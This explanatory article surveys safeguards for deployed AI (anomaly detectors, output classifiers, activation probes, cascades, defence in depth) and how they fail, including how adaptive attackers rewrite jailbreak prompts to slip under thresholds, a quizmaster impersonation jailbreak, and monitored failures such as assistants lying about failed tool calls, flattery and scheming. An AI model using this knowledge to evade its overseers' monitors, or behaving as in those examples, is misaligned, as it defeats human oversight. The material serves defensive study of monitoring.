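# Anomaly detection, active monitoring and explainability as layered defences for deployed AI systems

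## What does each of the three layers do, and whom is it meant to stop?

Organisations that deploy AI systems rarely trust the model to behave well on its own. They add separate safeguards, and three common ones are anomaly detection, active monitoring and explainability. An anomaly detector scores how unusual an input is and flags it if the score passes a threshold. Active monitoring checks live traffic, both user inputs and system outputs, for signs of harm or attack. Explainability tools help people understand why a system produced a particular output, usually after something has gone wrong. These safeguards are used on systems ranging from image models that look for disease in medical scans to chatbots, which run on large language models (programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it).

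Testing before release cannot replace these safeguards. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), points out that pre-release tests mostly take place in controlled settings and that a model can respond differently to the same input on different occasions.

### One request from start to finish

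Suppose someone asks a chatbot a chemistry question, and a full answer would amount to instructions for making a toxic gas at home.

The message first reaches an input check. An anomaly detector compares it with normal traffic, and a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) estimates whether the user is asking for something the operator forbids. Either can block the message or pass it on with a flag. A mistake here can be serious if later protection depends on the result. *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (2026) describes a design that gave extra protection only to prompts a classifier had flagged. Of 300 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, the classifier cleared 116 as safe, and those 116 accounted for 73% of the successful attacks. The paper's proposed defence protects every request and also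 checks the answer.

If the message passes, the model starts to compute a reply. Its developer has trained it to refuse requests like this one, and it often does. Monitoring can also act at this stage through an activation probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal numerical states. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) recommends such probes because they can catch a harmful answer before the model has produced the usable part, and because they are often harder for attackers to get past than filters that see only text. It adds that the probes need calibration and validation.

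The finished answer then goes through an output check. Some output classifiers read only the answer, while an exchange classifier also reads the prompt. In *A Layered Input-Output Defense*, the model reviews its own answer for harm in a fresh context that contains only the answer and the review instruction, and a refusal replaces the answer if the review finds a problem. The output check has a clear advantage in the chemistry case because the answer is recognizable as instructions, even though the question may have looked like a worried parent's. Separate classifiers on inputs and outputs are now standard for the most capable models, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), although classifiers that read text can add considerable delay and computation.

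Whatever the verdict, the system should log the message, the scores and the reply. *Runtime Verification for Deep Learning Systems* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) includes these records in its framework because engineers can later search them for failures that every monitor missed. The log also feeds stateful monitors, which keep track of earlier requests and check for patterns across them. Our chemistry question might be the fourth in a series of requests that each look harmless alone.

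A suspicious score leads to an alert. In the scheme of Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues, the monitor compares what it observes with an acceptable range and, depending on the result, can switch on a fallback measure or notify people. The technical side is simpler than the organisational side. Participants in the workshops behind the NIST review said the plan for responding to a detected anomaly was unclear.

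Investigation comes last, and explainability tools are mostly used at this stage. An analyst uses the log to try to work out why the input check passed the question and what in the question led the model to comply. One such tool, feature attribution, scores how much each part of an input contributed to an output. Its value depends on faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reflects what caused the output. If the diagnosis is right, the operator can retrain the classifier, adjust a threshold or suspend an account. At best, explainability shortens the time for which the same trick keeps working, but it does not stop the request that prompted the investigation.

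### Unusual inputs and hostile inputs

Three kinds of input cause most of the trouble, and people often confuse them.

An out-of-distribution input comes from a different source or class than the data the model was trained on. A model trained only on photographs of garden birds may label a photograph of a teapot as a bird, because bird names are its only possible outputs.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. For example, a model might label a photograph of a cat "toaster" after pixel changes too small for a person to see. Attackers look for the inputs that a model handles worst. Anish Athalye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said at a 2018 workshop, recorded in the National Academies' *Detection and Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks and Anomalies* (2019), that machine learning does very well in the average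 case and terribly in the worst case.

A jailbreak is a prompting technique that makes a language model give help its safeguards should block. For example, a visitor might pose as the quizmaster and get a museum's quiz chatbot to reveal answers it was instructed to keep secret.

An anomaly detector measures how unusual an input is, so it will tend to flag the teapot, which is unusual but innocent. It may well pass the quizmaster's message, which is mildly hostile but may be written in ordinary English. Classifiers that look for harmful content can miss a strange input that breaks the model, because such an input need not contain anything recognisably harmful.

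### Who or what is causing the trouble

The same alarm can have very different causes. Some alarms come from natural changes in the data that nobody intended. Torpmann-Hagen and colleagues cite work on systems that detect polyps (growths in the bowel), in which a change of medical centre or lighting significantly reduced detection rates, even though the developers had used training methods meant to help the systems cope with new conditions. This is the easiest case for an anomaly detector, because the lighting does not change in response to the detector. The NIST review accordingly separates functionality monitoring, which covers whether the system still works as intended, from security monitoring, which covers attacks and misuse.

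Filters work well against careless or casual misuse, where the user asks outright for something forbidden, or pastes in a jailbreak from a forum and gives up when it fails. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, rates filtering inputs and outputs as very effective at reducing accidental harms and misuse, but notes that filters remain vulnerable to some attacks. It also notes that many leading models now resist most of the well-known jailbreaks.

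An adaptive attacker knows that a defence is in place and designs attacks to get past it. The attacker may be a user or an outsider, and may have AI tools that write and try variations far faster than a person could. The safety report mentions one project that collected from the public over 60,000 successful attacks on state-of-the-art models. The report concludes that the success rate of attacks has been falling but is still relatively high.

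Testing a detector against one of these causes gives little evidence of how well it handles the others. For example, a detector that reliably flags new hospital lighting may still miss someone who is trying to look normal.

### What the attacker knows

Adaptive attackers differ in how much of the system they can see. NIST's (2025) taxonomy of adversarial machine learning classifies attacks partly by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Slides by Vassilev on NIST's website give the usual three levels of knowledge as white-box, gray-box and black-box.

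A white-box attacker has access to everything, including the weights, which are the numbers a model learned in training that determine its behaviour. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access to that model. The attacker can rehearse privately for as long as they like, and the operator's log has no record of them until the real attempt. Gray-box covers the cases in between, such as knowing which kind of detector the operator uses but not having a copy of it.

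A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Athalye told the National Academies workshop that black-box models are still vulnerable, including a commercial Google image-recognition service that gave attackers an even more restricted view.

In the black-box setting, the attacker's progress depends heavily on what the system returns. If it returns a score, the attacker learns after each attempt whether the last change helped. If it reveals only whether it blocked the request, the attacker needs more attempts to make the same progress. Each attempt passes through the operator's monitors and leaves a record, so hiding the score pushes the attacker into behaviour that a stateful monitor has some chance of noticing, though it does not improve the detector itself.

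A claim such as "the monitor catches 95% of attacks" means little without a description of the attacker. The same monitor could catch 95% of attacks from people who have never heard of it and almost none from someone with a copy on their own computer.

### Scores, thresholds and the ROC curve

Nearly all these detectors and monitors produce a score and flag any input that scores above a threshold, which someone has to choose. The catch rate is the share of harmful inputs that a monitor flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that it flags. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but cannot reduce it.

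As an illustration, suppose a tester runs 200 harmful and 10,000 harmless messages through a monitor that scores each one from 0 to 1.

| Flag if the score is at least | Harmful messages flagged (of 200) | Catch rate | Harmless messages flagged (of 10,000) | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90 | 45% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 150 | 75% | 100 | 1% |
| 0.5 | 180 | 90% | 500 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 196 | 98% | 2,000 | 20% |

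Each row shows the same monitor at a different threshold. If the tester plots the false-positive rate along the bottom and the catch rate up the side, each row becomes a point, and the line through the points for all thresholds is the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. A monitor that guessed at random would trace the diagonal, and a perfect one would go up the left edge and then along the top.

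Researchers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which equals the probability that a random harmful message scores higher than a random harmless one, with ties counting half. Joining the points in the table with straight lines gives a high area, about 0.97, but an operator who can tolerate only one false alarm per thousand harmless messages has to use the top row, where the monitor misses more than half of the harmful ones. Many operators need a similarly low false-positive rate, because harmful messages are usually such a tiny share of traffic that even a low rate produces mostly false alarms. For them, the catch rate at a stated false-positive rate is far more informative than the area.

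The curve also describes only the messages in the test. If harmless traffic changes after release, the false-positive rate can drift even though the threshold stays the same. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) makes the related point that a chosen threshold will not reliably keep false positives within a strict budget unless the monitor is calibrated, meaning that its scores match how often the flagged event really occurs. An adaptive attacker who can rewrite harmful messages until they all score below 0.3 reduces the catch rate to zero in every row of the table. The false-positive rates do not change, so an operator who watched only the number of false alarms would not notice the attack.

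### Defence in depth

Since every row of such a table lets some harmful messages through, operators add further safeguards that can stop what the first one misses. Engineers call this defence in depth. The phrase comes from military planning, where it means several lines of defence instead of one strong front. Nuclear engineers adopted it for the successive barriers between reactor fuel and the outside world. In computer security it describes networks that combine a firewall, access controls and intrusion detection, so that an intruder who gets past one still has to deal with the rest.

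The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines the strategy as multiple layers of *independent* safeguards, and much of the benefit depends on that independence. If two monitors each miss one harmful request in ten, together they miss one in a hundred only if their misses are unrelated, which has to be established by testing. The report's example combines a safety-trained model with input filters, output filters and content monitors. It also warns that evidence on how well safeguards work across real uses is limited, and that developers vary widely in how much they disclose.

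*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends combining detectors with deterministic controls, which are fixed rules that limit what a system can do whatever the model outputs. Examples are read-only access by default, a list of permitted network addresses, and human approval before any irreversible step. The survey prefers fixed rules wherever an engineer can state the requirement outside the model, which seems sound to the extent that such rules have no score for an attacker to lower. These rules suit an AI agent that sends payments, but they do much less for a chatbot whose harmful output is simply text, because the operator needs a detector to judge what the text means.

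### What Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires

European law will require part of this practice for "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* page treats accidents and attacks separately. Paragraph 4 requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which may involve backup or fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires it to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter its use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for tampering with training data or pre-trained components, adversarial examples, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

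The article sets no catch rate and prescribes no particular detector. It does not use the word "jailbreak", though a jailbreak arguably counts as an input designed to make a model err. It seems less clear whether a registered user who jailbreaks a system is an "unauthorised third party". Paragraph 2 leaves measurement to benchmarks and methods that the Commission is to encourage. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) is partly intended to inform that work.

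These rules do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, set the start date at 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. *AI Act* (2025), a timeline from the European Parliament's research service with updates to October 2026, shows that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then.

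## How does an anomaly detector recognise an unusual input?

Article 15 does not specify how a detector should measure unusualness, and engineers have several methods for doing so. Most methods run the input through an existing model and compute a single score from the result, so the operator does not have to retrain the model or collect unusual inputs in advance. Researchers developed the main scores for image classifiers and later adapted them to language models.

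### Confidence and energy

The simplest score is the classifier's own confidence. For each class it knows, a classifier computes a raw number called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k | x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

An anomaly detector can use the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the highest probability a classifier assigns to any class for a given input. The detector flags the input if its MSP is too low, because a classifier should be less confident about inputs unlike those it learned from.

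Suppose a classifier is trained only on cats and dogs, and its operator flags every photograph with a maximum softmax probability (MSP) below 0.9. A photograph of an aeroplane happens to look more like a cat than a dog in the features the classifier learned to compare, so it gets a logit of 4 for cat and 0 for dog. Its MSP is e⁴ / (e⁴ + 1), or 0.98, so the detector lets it through as a cat. A photograph of a real cat, half under a blanket, gets logits of 0.4 and 0. Its MSP is 0.60, so the detector flags it. The detector is wrong both times, even though nobody is attacking it. Softmax divides all the probability between cat and dog, so the aeroplane's 0.98 means only that it looks far more like a cat than a dog in those features.

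The energy score uses the same logits:

E(x) = −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The higher an input's energy, the more unusual it counts as. MSP depends only on the differences between the logits, while energy also depends on their overall size. Logits of (4, 0) and (10, 6) both give an MSP of 0.98, but their energies are about −4 and −10. This dependence on size helps if normal inputs tend to produce larger logits than unusual ones. It does not help with our two photographs, because the aeroplane's energy is −4.0 and the cat's is −0.9, so the cat still counts as more unusual.

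### Distance in feature space

Mahalanobis distance bypasses the final probabilities. Before a network computes its logits, it condenses the input into a list of numbers called features. The developer records the features of the training images and calculates their average μₖ for each class k. The developer also calculates a covariance matrix S, which describes how much the features vary around those averages and how they vary together. For a new input with features f, the score is the squared distance to the nearest class average:

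D²(x) = minₖ (f − μₖ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (f − μₖ)

The S⁻¹ in the middle adjusts for normal variation, so a deviation counts more where normal inputs vary less. Suppose the features vary independently. An input 20 units from the average on a feature with a standard deviation of 10 adds 4 to the score, while an input 5 units from the average on a feature with a standard deviation of 1 adds 25. An aeroplane can get a high score even when the classifier gives it a 98% probability of being a cat, provided the network computes some feature in which aeroplanes and cats differ.

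### Likelihood and perplexity

A generative model learns what the training data look like as a whole, without needing classes. It assigns each input a probability density p(x), and the detector flags inputs with low p(x).

For text, the usual version of this score is perplexity. A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The perplexity of a prompt with N tokens is

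PPL = exp( −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

A perplexity filter blocks prompts whose perplexity is above a set value. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gave every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity would be 10. Gibberish scores higher than ordinary prose, so the filter can block it without blocking most normal prompts. Like other anomaly detectors, the filter can pass a harmful request written in ordinary English.

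Averaging over the whole text also hides short oddities. Suppose ordinary tokens each have a probability of one in five, and five strange tokens each have a probability of one in ten thousand. Those five tokens raise the perplexity of a ten-token prompt from 5 to about 224, but they raise that of a hundred-token prompt only to 7.3. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, saw this effect in real conversations. Perplexity worked well on fawning answers, where flattering words appear throughout, and poorly on conversations in which an assistant lied about a failed software call, where only a few tokens were unusual.

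### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that mistakes like those with the aeroplane and the cat are inherent in the approach. An operator wants to know whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, but MSP and energy measure how uncertain the classifier is about which of its known labels to choose, and Mahalanobis distance measures how far the input's features lie from those of the training data. Inputs from a different distribution often, but not necessarily, produce high uncertainty or distant features, which is why the scores can do reasonably well on benchmarks.

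Li and colleagues' main evidence on features is an oracle test. They took four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and three sets of images from outside those classes. For each pairing of network and image set, they trained a linear classifier, the oracle, on the features of both normal and out-of-distribution images, then tested it on further images of both kinds. A real detector never has such out-of-distribution examples in advance, so they treat the oracle's result as the best any detector could achieve with those features. On the harder sets, even the oracle could not separate the two groups cleanly. They call the remaining error irreducible because no formula can recover distinguishing information that the features do not contain. The limit is approximate, since a non-linear classifier might separate some images that a linear one cannot.

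The other difficulty is knowing which features matter. Li and colleagues applied principal component analysis, which finds the main directions in which data vary, to normal and out-of-distribution images together. They kept the number of directions that gave Mahalanobis distance its best result. This raised the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) by more than 10 percentage points on average. For the two vision transformers, a newer type of image network, it closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But this choice required the out-of-distribution images, and directions that helped one of the transformers detect one set of new images made it worse at detecting the other two.

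A detector that relies on a network's features can miss an unusual input if those features lack the information that sets it apart. Li and colleagues trained a network to classify aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy, and then gave it photographs of dogs. A network doesn't need features that distinguish cats from dogs to tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

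As in the invented example, confidence was low for some normal images and high for some unusual ones. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so low confidence in any one label is reasonable. When Li and colleagues used confidence to separate these normal images from out-of-distribution ones, the AUROC was only around 0.6. Pictures of stripes got confidence scores that looked just like those of normal images. Across 14 models and three sets of new images, with thresholds that let 95% of normal images pass, MSP also let through 66.5% of the out-of-distribution ones, and energy did little better.

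A detector can model the training distribution directly and flag inputs with a low likelihood, p(x). Li and colleagues object that a low p(x) does not imply a high probability that x came from another source. By Bayes' rule, that probability depends on the ratio of x's density under that source to its density under the normal one, and a generative model of normal data gives only the second density.

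Li and colleagues give an example with single numbers. Normal values follow a bell curve centred on 0, unusual ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A model that fits the normal data perfectly flags values far from 0 on either side, although a large negative value is almost certainly normal. Its AUROC is about 0.86. A badly wrong model, centred far to the left, treats larger numbers as more unusual, and its AUROC approaches 0.92, the best possible. Similarly, as they made a generative model of ImageNet features fit the normal data less well, it became steadily better at detecting new classes.

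A likelihood score also depends on distinctions the operator may not care about. Suppose half the pictures in a collection show cats of 10 breeds and half show dogs of 1,000 breeds. A model that accurately learned how common each breed is would rate a typical dog as about a hundred times less likely than a typical cat. That ranking would not help an operator who wanted to detect other animals.

### Larger models, ensembles and extra training data

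Developers have tried several remedies, and Li and colleagues argue that none of them changes what the scores measure.

Larger models help because more capacity and more varied training data give a network more features, some of which happen to distinguish things it was not trained to classify. But progress is slow on classes that look similar. The largest network tested, pre-trained on internet-scale data, still had more than 5% irreducible error on the hardest set. The best available detector also performed well below the oracle, because making a network larger does not reveal which features will matter.

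An ensemble is a group of separately trained models that flags an input as unusual when its members disagree. The disagreement reflects uncertainty about the right parameters when data are limited, so it shrinks as the data grow. With unlimited photographs of cats and dogs to train on, the members could all classify an aeroplane as a cat. Li and colleagues tested a related Bayesian method, which represents the same uncertainty within a single model, and its detection got worse as they added normal training data. Mitros, Pakrashi and Mac Namee (2020) had earlier found, in *Ramifications of Approximate Posterior Inference for Bayesian Deep Learning*, that Bayesian networks detected out-of-distribution images better than ordinary networks did, although even the best ones did worse when the normal and new classes overlapped slightly.

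Outlier exposure adds unusual examples to the training data and trains the classifier to be uncertain about them. The developer minimises

L = E[ℓ(f(x), y)] + α E[ℓ(f(x′), u)]

where ℓ is the usual prediction error, x is a normal example with label y, x′ is an outlier, u gives every class equal probability, and α sets the weight of the second term. The difficulty lies in choosing the outliers. *AP-OOD* (2026) notes that developers can rarely find training examples that fully represent the unusual inputs to come, so they use a large, varied collection of other data as a stand-in. When Li and colleagues tried this with a small image classifier, detection improved for most new categories but not for handwritten digits, which look nothing like photographs. There was also a cost. Accuracy fell by more than 10% on familiar objects in altered or degraded images, because the training had made the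 network uncertain about so much else. An operator who wants a medical classifier to cope with a new scanner might lose more than the detector gains.

A developer could instead add a class for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of anything else. The network correctly rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but could not reliably reject hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

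### When detection can work

Despite this criticism, the bottles and cans suggest that a detector can succeed if its developer can specify in advance how unusual inputs will differ from normal ones. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) works out mathematically what the developer would need to know when the detector learns only from normal examples.

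Reliably detecting unusual inputs is impossible in general if the only assumption is that they never overlap with normal ones. Any finite set of examples is consistent with infinitely many distributions of normal inputs, and a detector cannot guard against every possibility without rejecting many normal inputs. Garov and Chaudhuri show that if a share α of inputs is out of distribution, no method can guarantee an expected error rate below α(1 − α). For α = 0.1 that bound is 9%, barely below the 10% error rate of never flagging anything.

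The result changes if every unusual input is known to lie more than a distance τ from every possible normal one. The detector can then draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and accept any input inside one of the balls. No unusual input can fall inside a ball, so the detector never misses one. It raises false alarms for normal inputs outside the balls, but their share tends to zero as training examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri prove similar results without a fixed gap if the probability density of either the normal or the unusual inputs changes smoothly enough.

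Even with these guarantees, nobody can say in advance how many examples will be enough unless the developer also knows how widely the normal data can spread. The developer also has to justify the assumption of a gap, which may be easy for teapots among garden birds but hard for dogs among cats. An attacker can also choose inputs that close the gap.

Benchmark results support the theory that detection success depends on the type of input. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 differently trained versions of the same ImageNet network, using eight sets of out-of-distribution images. No detector was best in every case. The type of unusual image explained 34% of the variation in AUROC, and images similar to the normal classes were the hardest to detect. The pairing of network and detector explained another 21%, more than either did alone.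 Detection improved with the network's accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard network, and then declined slightly.

Krumpl and colleagues' results also directly test part of Li and colleagues' argument. MSP distinguished unusual images from correctly classified normal ones with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified normal ones with an AUROC of only 0.68, as one would expect if MSP mostly measures the classifier's uncertainty. A detector called GRAM, which uses statistics from many layers of the network, scored 0.90 in both cases, so the complaint about uncertainty does not apply to every detector. However, GRAM still relies on the network's features and cannot use information that they lack.

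Some apparent failures are caused by faults in the test. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (Balachandran, 2026) describes a detector for scanned documents that had to flag memos as unusual and managed an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The normal training examples had included memos, so classing them as familiar was correct. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the AUROC rose to 0.911. However, a gap like the one in the oracle test remained. Across 19 clean settings, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both normal and unusual inputs separated them with an AUROC between 0.87 and 1.00, and no detector trained only on normal data matched it.

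Even when a detector correctly flags an unusual input, its score is little help in finding the cause. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared several detectors on small photographs and found that they separated normal images from unusual ones well. But different kinds of unusual images got heavily overlapping scores, and identifying the kind from the scores was much less accurate. An operator who sees a high score may not know whether to suspect a broken camera or an attack.

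### Tests on language-model conversations

Detectors can do very well on a narrow text task. *AP-OOD*, for example, reports a mean AUROC of 0.96 for text summarisation. General-purpose chatbots are harder to protect because their normal traffic covers almost every subject.

*Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the most encouraging results, from a detector trained on about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. Three text-embedding models convert each new prompt into lists of numbers, which the detector uses to measure how well the prompt fits in with its nearest neighbours among the safe ones. On six collections of toxic or hateful text, the better of two versions had an AUROC of at least 0.96. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the toxic text, it flagged between 2% and 19% of safe prompts. At the same catch rate, standard out-of-distribution scores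 mostly flagged more than 90% of safe prompts.

The results were much weaker for harmful requests to chatbots. When set to catch 95% of harmful prompts, the same version flagged 17% of safe prompts on one test set, but 45% on JailbreakBench and 59% on HarmBench. On XSTest, whose harmful prompts closely resemble harmless ones, the two versions had AUROCs of only 0.58 and 0.68. In the toxicity tests, the detector may partly have recognised a difference in writing style, because the toxic text came largely from social media and online comments, while the safe prompts were instructions for chatbots.

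Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) show how serious that kind of confusion can be in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*. They fitted detectors to the internal states of six language models, using only safe data. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.91, compared with 0.97 to 0.99 for a probe trained on labelled harmful examples. The difference was larger at a realistic threshold with a 5% false-positive rate, where Mahalanobis distance caught 26% to 64% of harmful cases and the probe caught 88% to 96%.

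Chen and colleagues then added two kinds of harmless text that had not been in the training data. One of their own detectors had been at least as good as Mahalanobis distance on most of the models, but its AUROC now ranged from 0.27 to 0.75. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so harmless inputs tended to look more unusual than harmful ones. Adjusting the scores with labelled examples, only 1% of the harmful data and 1% of the new harmless data, raised the range to between 0.96 and 0.99. However, this adjustment gives up the method's main attraction, which was that it needed no harmful examples.

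Feng and colleagues tested the more practical option of adding an anomaly detector to an existing safety classifier, or guard model. They trained the guard model on a set of harmful conversations, then tested it on seven kinds of failure that the set left out, including jailbreaks, scheming and extreme flattery. The combined score was the guard model's score plus λ times the anomaly score. They chose the largest λ that did not reduce the catch rate for familiar kinds of harm. They set all thresholds to allow a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary safe conversations.

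| Monitor | Average catch rate, seven new failures | Catch rate, jailbreaks | Harmless Swahili conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 38.8% | 46.3% | 0.0% |
| Ensemble of five guard models | 37.1% | 48.4% | 0.0% |
| Guard model + perplexity | 43.1% | 61.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard model + Mahalanobis | 44.8% | 64.7% | 98.4% |
| Guard model + both | 45.7% | 70.0% | 97.8% |

Combining methods improves detection, especially of jailbreaks. In another series of tests, the best combination built on a small model did at least as well as a guard model about 20 times larger working alone. The five-member ensemble did not improve results because its members' scores were highly correlated. Every method caught less than a fifth of the cases in which the assistant lied about its use of software tools or wrote insecure code.

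The Swahili column covers harmless conversations that Feng and colleagues had machine-translated. The Mahalanobis detector flagged nearly all of them because its training data contained nothing similar. A company that tested such a monitor only on English traffic would measure a false-positive rate of 1% and then block almost every Swahili speaker. After Feng and colleagues added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the detector's training data, the false-positive rate fell to 7.6% and the average catch rate stayed at 44.8%.

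*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) uses a similar update for hostile inputs. It flags prompts with unusually high energy, then trains the guard model to recognise each new type of jailbreak found among them. Both kinds of update depend on someone correctly separating harmful flagged inputs from those that are only new.

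## How many false alarms can a monitor afford?

Someone has to sort the flagged inputs into harmful and harmless, and on a large service nearly all of them may be harmless. This can happen even with an accurate monitor, because harmless inputs so outnumber harmful ones that even a low error rate can produce many false alarms.

### The share of alarms that are real

The answer depends on the base rate b (the share of all traffic that is harmful), the catch rate c and the false-positive rate f. Among N requests, Nb are harmful, and the monitor flags Nbc of them. The other N(1 − b) are harmless, and the monitor flags N(1 − b)f of those. Dividing the real alarms by all the alarms gives the precision:

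precision = bc / (bc + (1 − b)f)

If a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day and 1 in 100,000 is harmful, it receives 100 harmful requests a day. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones would flag 90 harmful requests a day, along with about 10,000 harmless ones. Only about 0.9% of its alarms would be real.

Even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful requests, still only 1% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 110,000.

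People who overlook this commit the base-rate fallacy. It is an easy mistake to make, because test sets usually contain far more harmful material than real traffic does. Here is the same monitor at different base rates:

| Share of traffic that is harmful | Share of alarms that are real | False alarms per real alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| 8% | 98.7% | 0.01 |
| 1% | 90.1% | 0.1 |
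| 0.1% | 47.4% | 1.1 |
| 0.001% | 0.9% | 111 |

Some recent tests correct for this. *SITO* (2026), which tests a commercial text-moderation service, also calculates precision at base rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. It uses the pessimistic ends of the confidence intervals, because a test with no false alarms would otherwise imply a precision of 100% at any base rate. A tester who sees no false alarms among 1,000 harmless messages can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the false-positive rate is below about 0.3%. Showing that the false-positive rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 harmless messages with no false alarms.

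*PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether models can predict misconduct before it happens, and assumes a base rate of 8%. Even at that rate, none of the models had the balance of precision and catch rate that the paper describes as necessary for reliable use. The base rate in our example is 1 in 100,000, which is 8,000 times lower. The real rate for a chatbot is hard to measure, because if it is that low, a random sample of 10,000 requests would contain no harmful ones about nine times out of ten.

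### Adding a second check

A cascade can remove most of the false alarms. Suppose a second monitor checks only the requests that the first one flagged, catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. If the two monitors' errors are independent, 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones remain, so 45% of the alarms are real. The overall catch rate drops from 90% to 81%, because a harmful request is now caught only if both monitors flag it.

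That 1% may be far too optimistic. The harmless requests that reach the second monitor are the ones the first wrongly flagged as harmful, such as chemistry homework, crime fiction and questions about computer viruses. A second monitor trained on similar data may well make the same mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 30% of these requests, about 3,000 false alarms would remain and the precision would be 2.6%. A tester should therefore measure the second monitor's false-positive rate on the first monitor's false alarms, because measuring it on ordinary traffic would underestimate it. Shared blind spots matter less here than in defence in depth, because the second monitor never receives a request that the first one misses.

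Even the first monitor's false-positive rate depends on which harmless messages the tester uses. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), researchers set several monitors to flag 1% of harmless opening messages from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. At the same thresholds, the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from another collection, LMSYS-Chat-1M. When the thresholds were raised to get back to 1%, WildGuard, one of the monitors, let through 258 of 344 test requests, up from 177.

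### What network security learned

Network security engineers met this problem decades ago. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes a hypothetical small installation that logs a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting ten records. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the security officer would get about 100 false alarms a day and at most two real ones, counting every ten records as one event.

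Axelsson thought the officer would soon ignore all the alarms. Nobody had run experiments on this in computer security, so the evidence came from studies of power stations, paper mills and ships, which suggested that most operators would lose faith in a device long before half its alarms were false. The article also repeats security advice, traced to 1948, that an intruder should tackle an alarm system while the building is operating normally, because the staff will be used to false alarms.

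All the anomaly detectors that Axelsson reviewed had false-positive rates at least ten times too high. Some signature-based detectors, which look for known attack patterns, came close to the required rate, but they caught a much smaller share of new attacks. Axelsson also described the fallacy in reverse. When intrusions are rare, the absence of an alarm is almost always correct, however bad the detector. In our chatbot example, 99.9999% of the requests that pass the monitor are harmless, compared with 99.999% of all requests.

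Ten years later, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson asked in *Outside the Closed World* (2010) why so few organisations used machine-learning anomaly detectors on working networks, despite extensive research. One reason they gave was the harm that errors do. An online shop can recommend the wrong book most of the time and lose little, but every false alarm takes an analyst's time and a single missed intrusion can be disastrous. An AI company's reviewers face the same problem.

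Sommer and Paxson also pointed out that network traffic varies so much that it is hard to say what normal traffic looks like. This problem is probably worse for chatbots, as the detector that flagged nearly every harmless Swahili conversation suggests. They also complained that realistic test data was scarce, largely because real traffic is private. Academic researchers who study chatbots still face that shortage, although a large AI company can at least calibrate its monitors on its own traffic.

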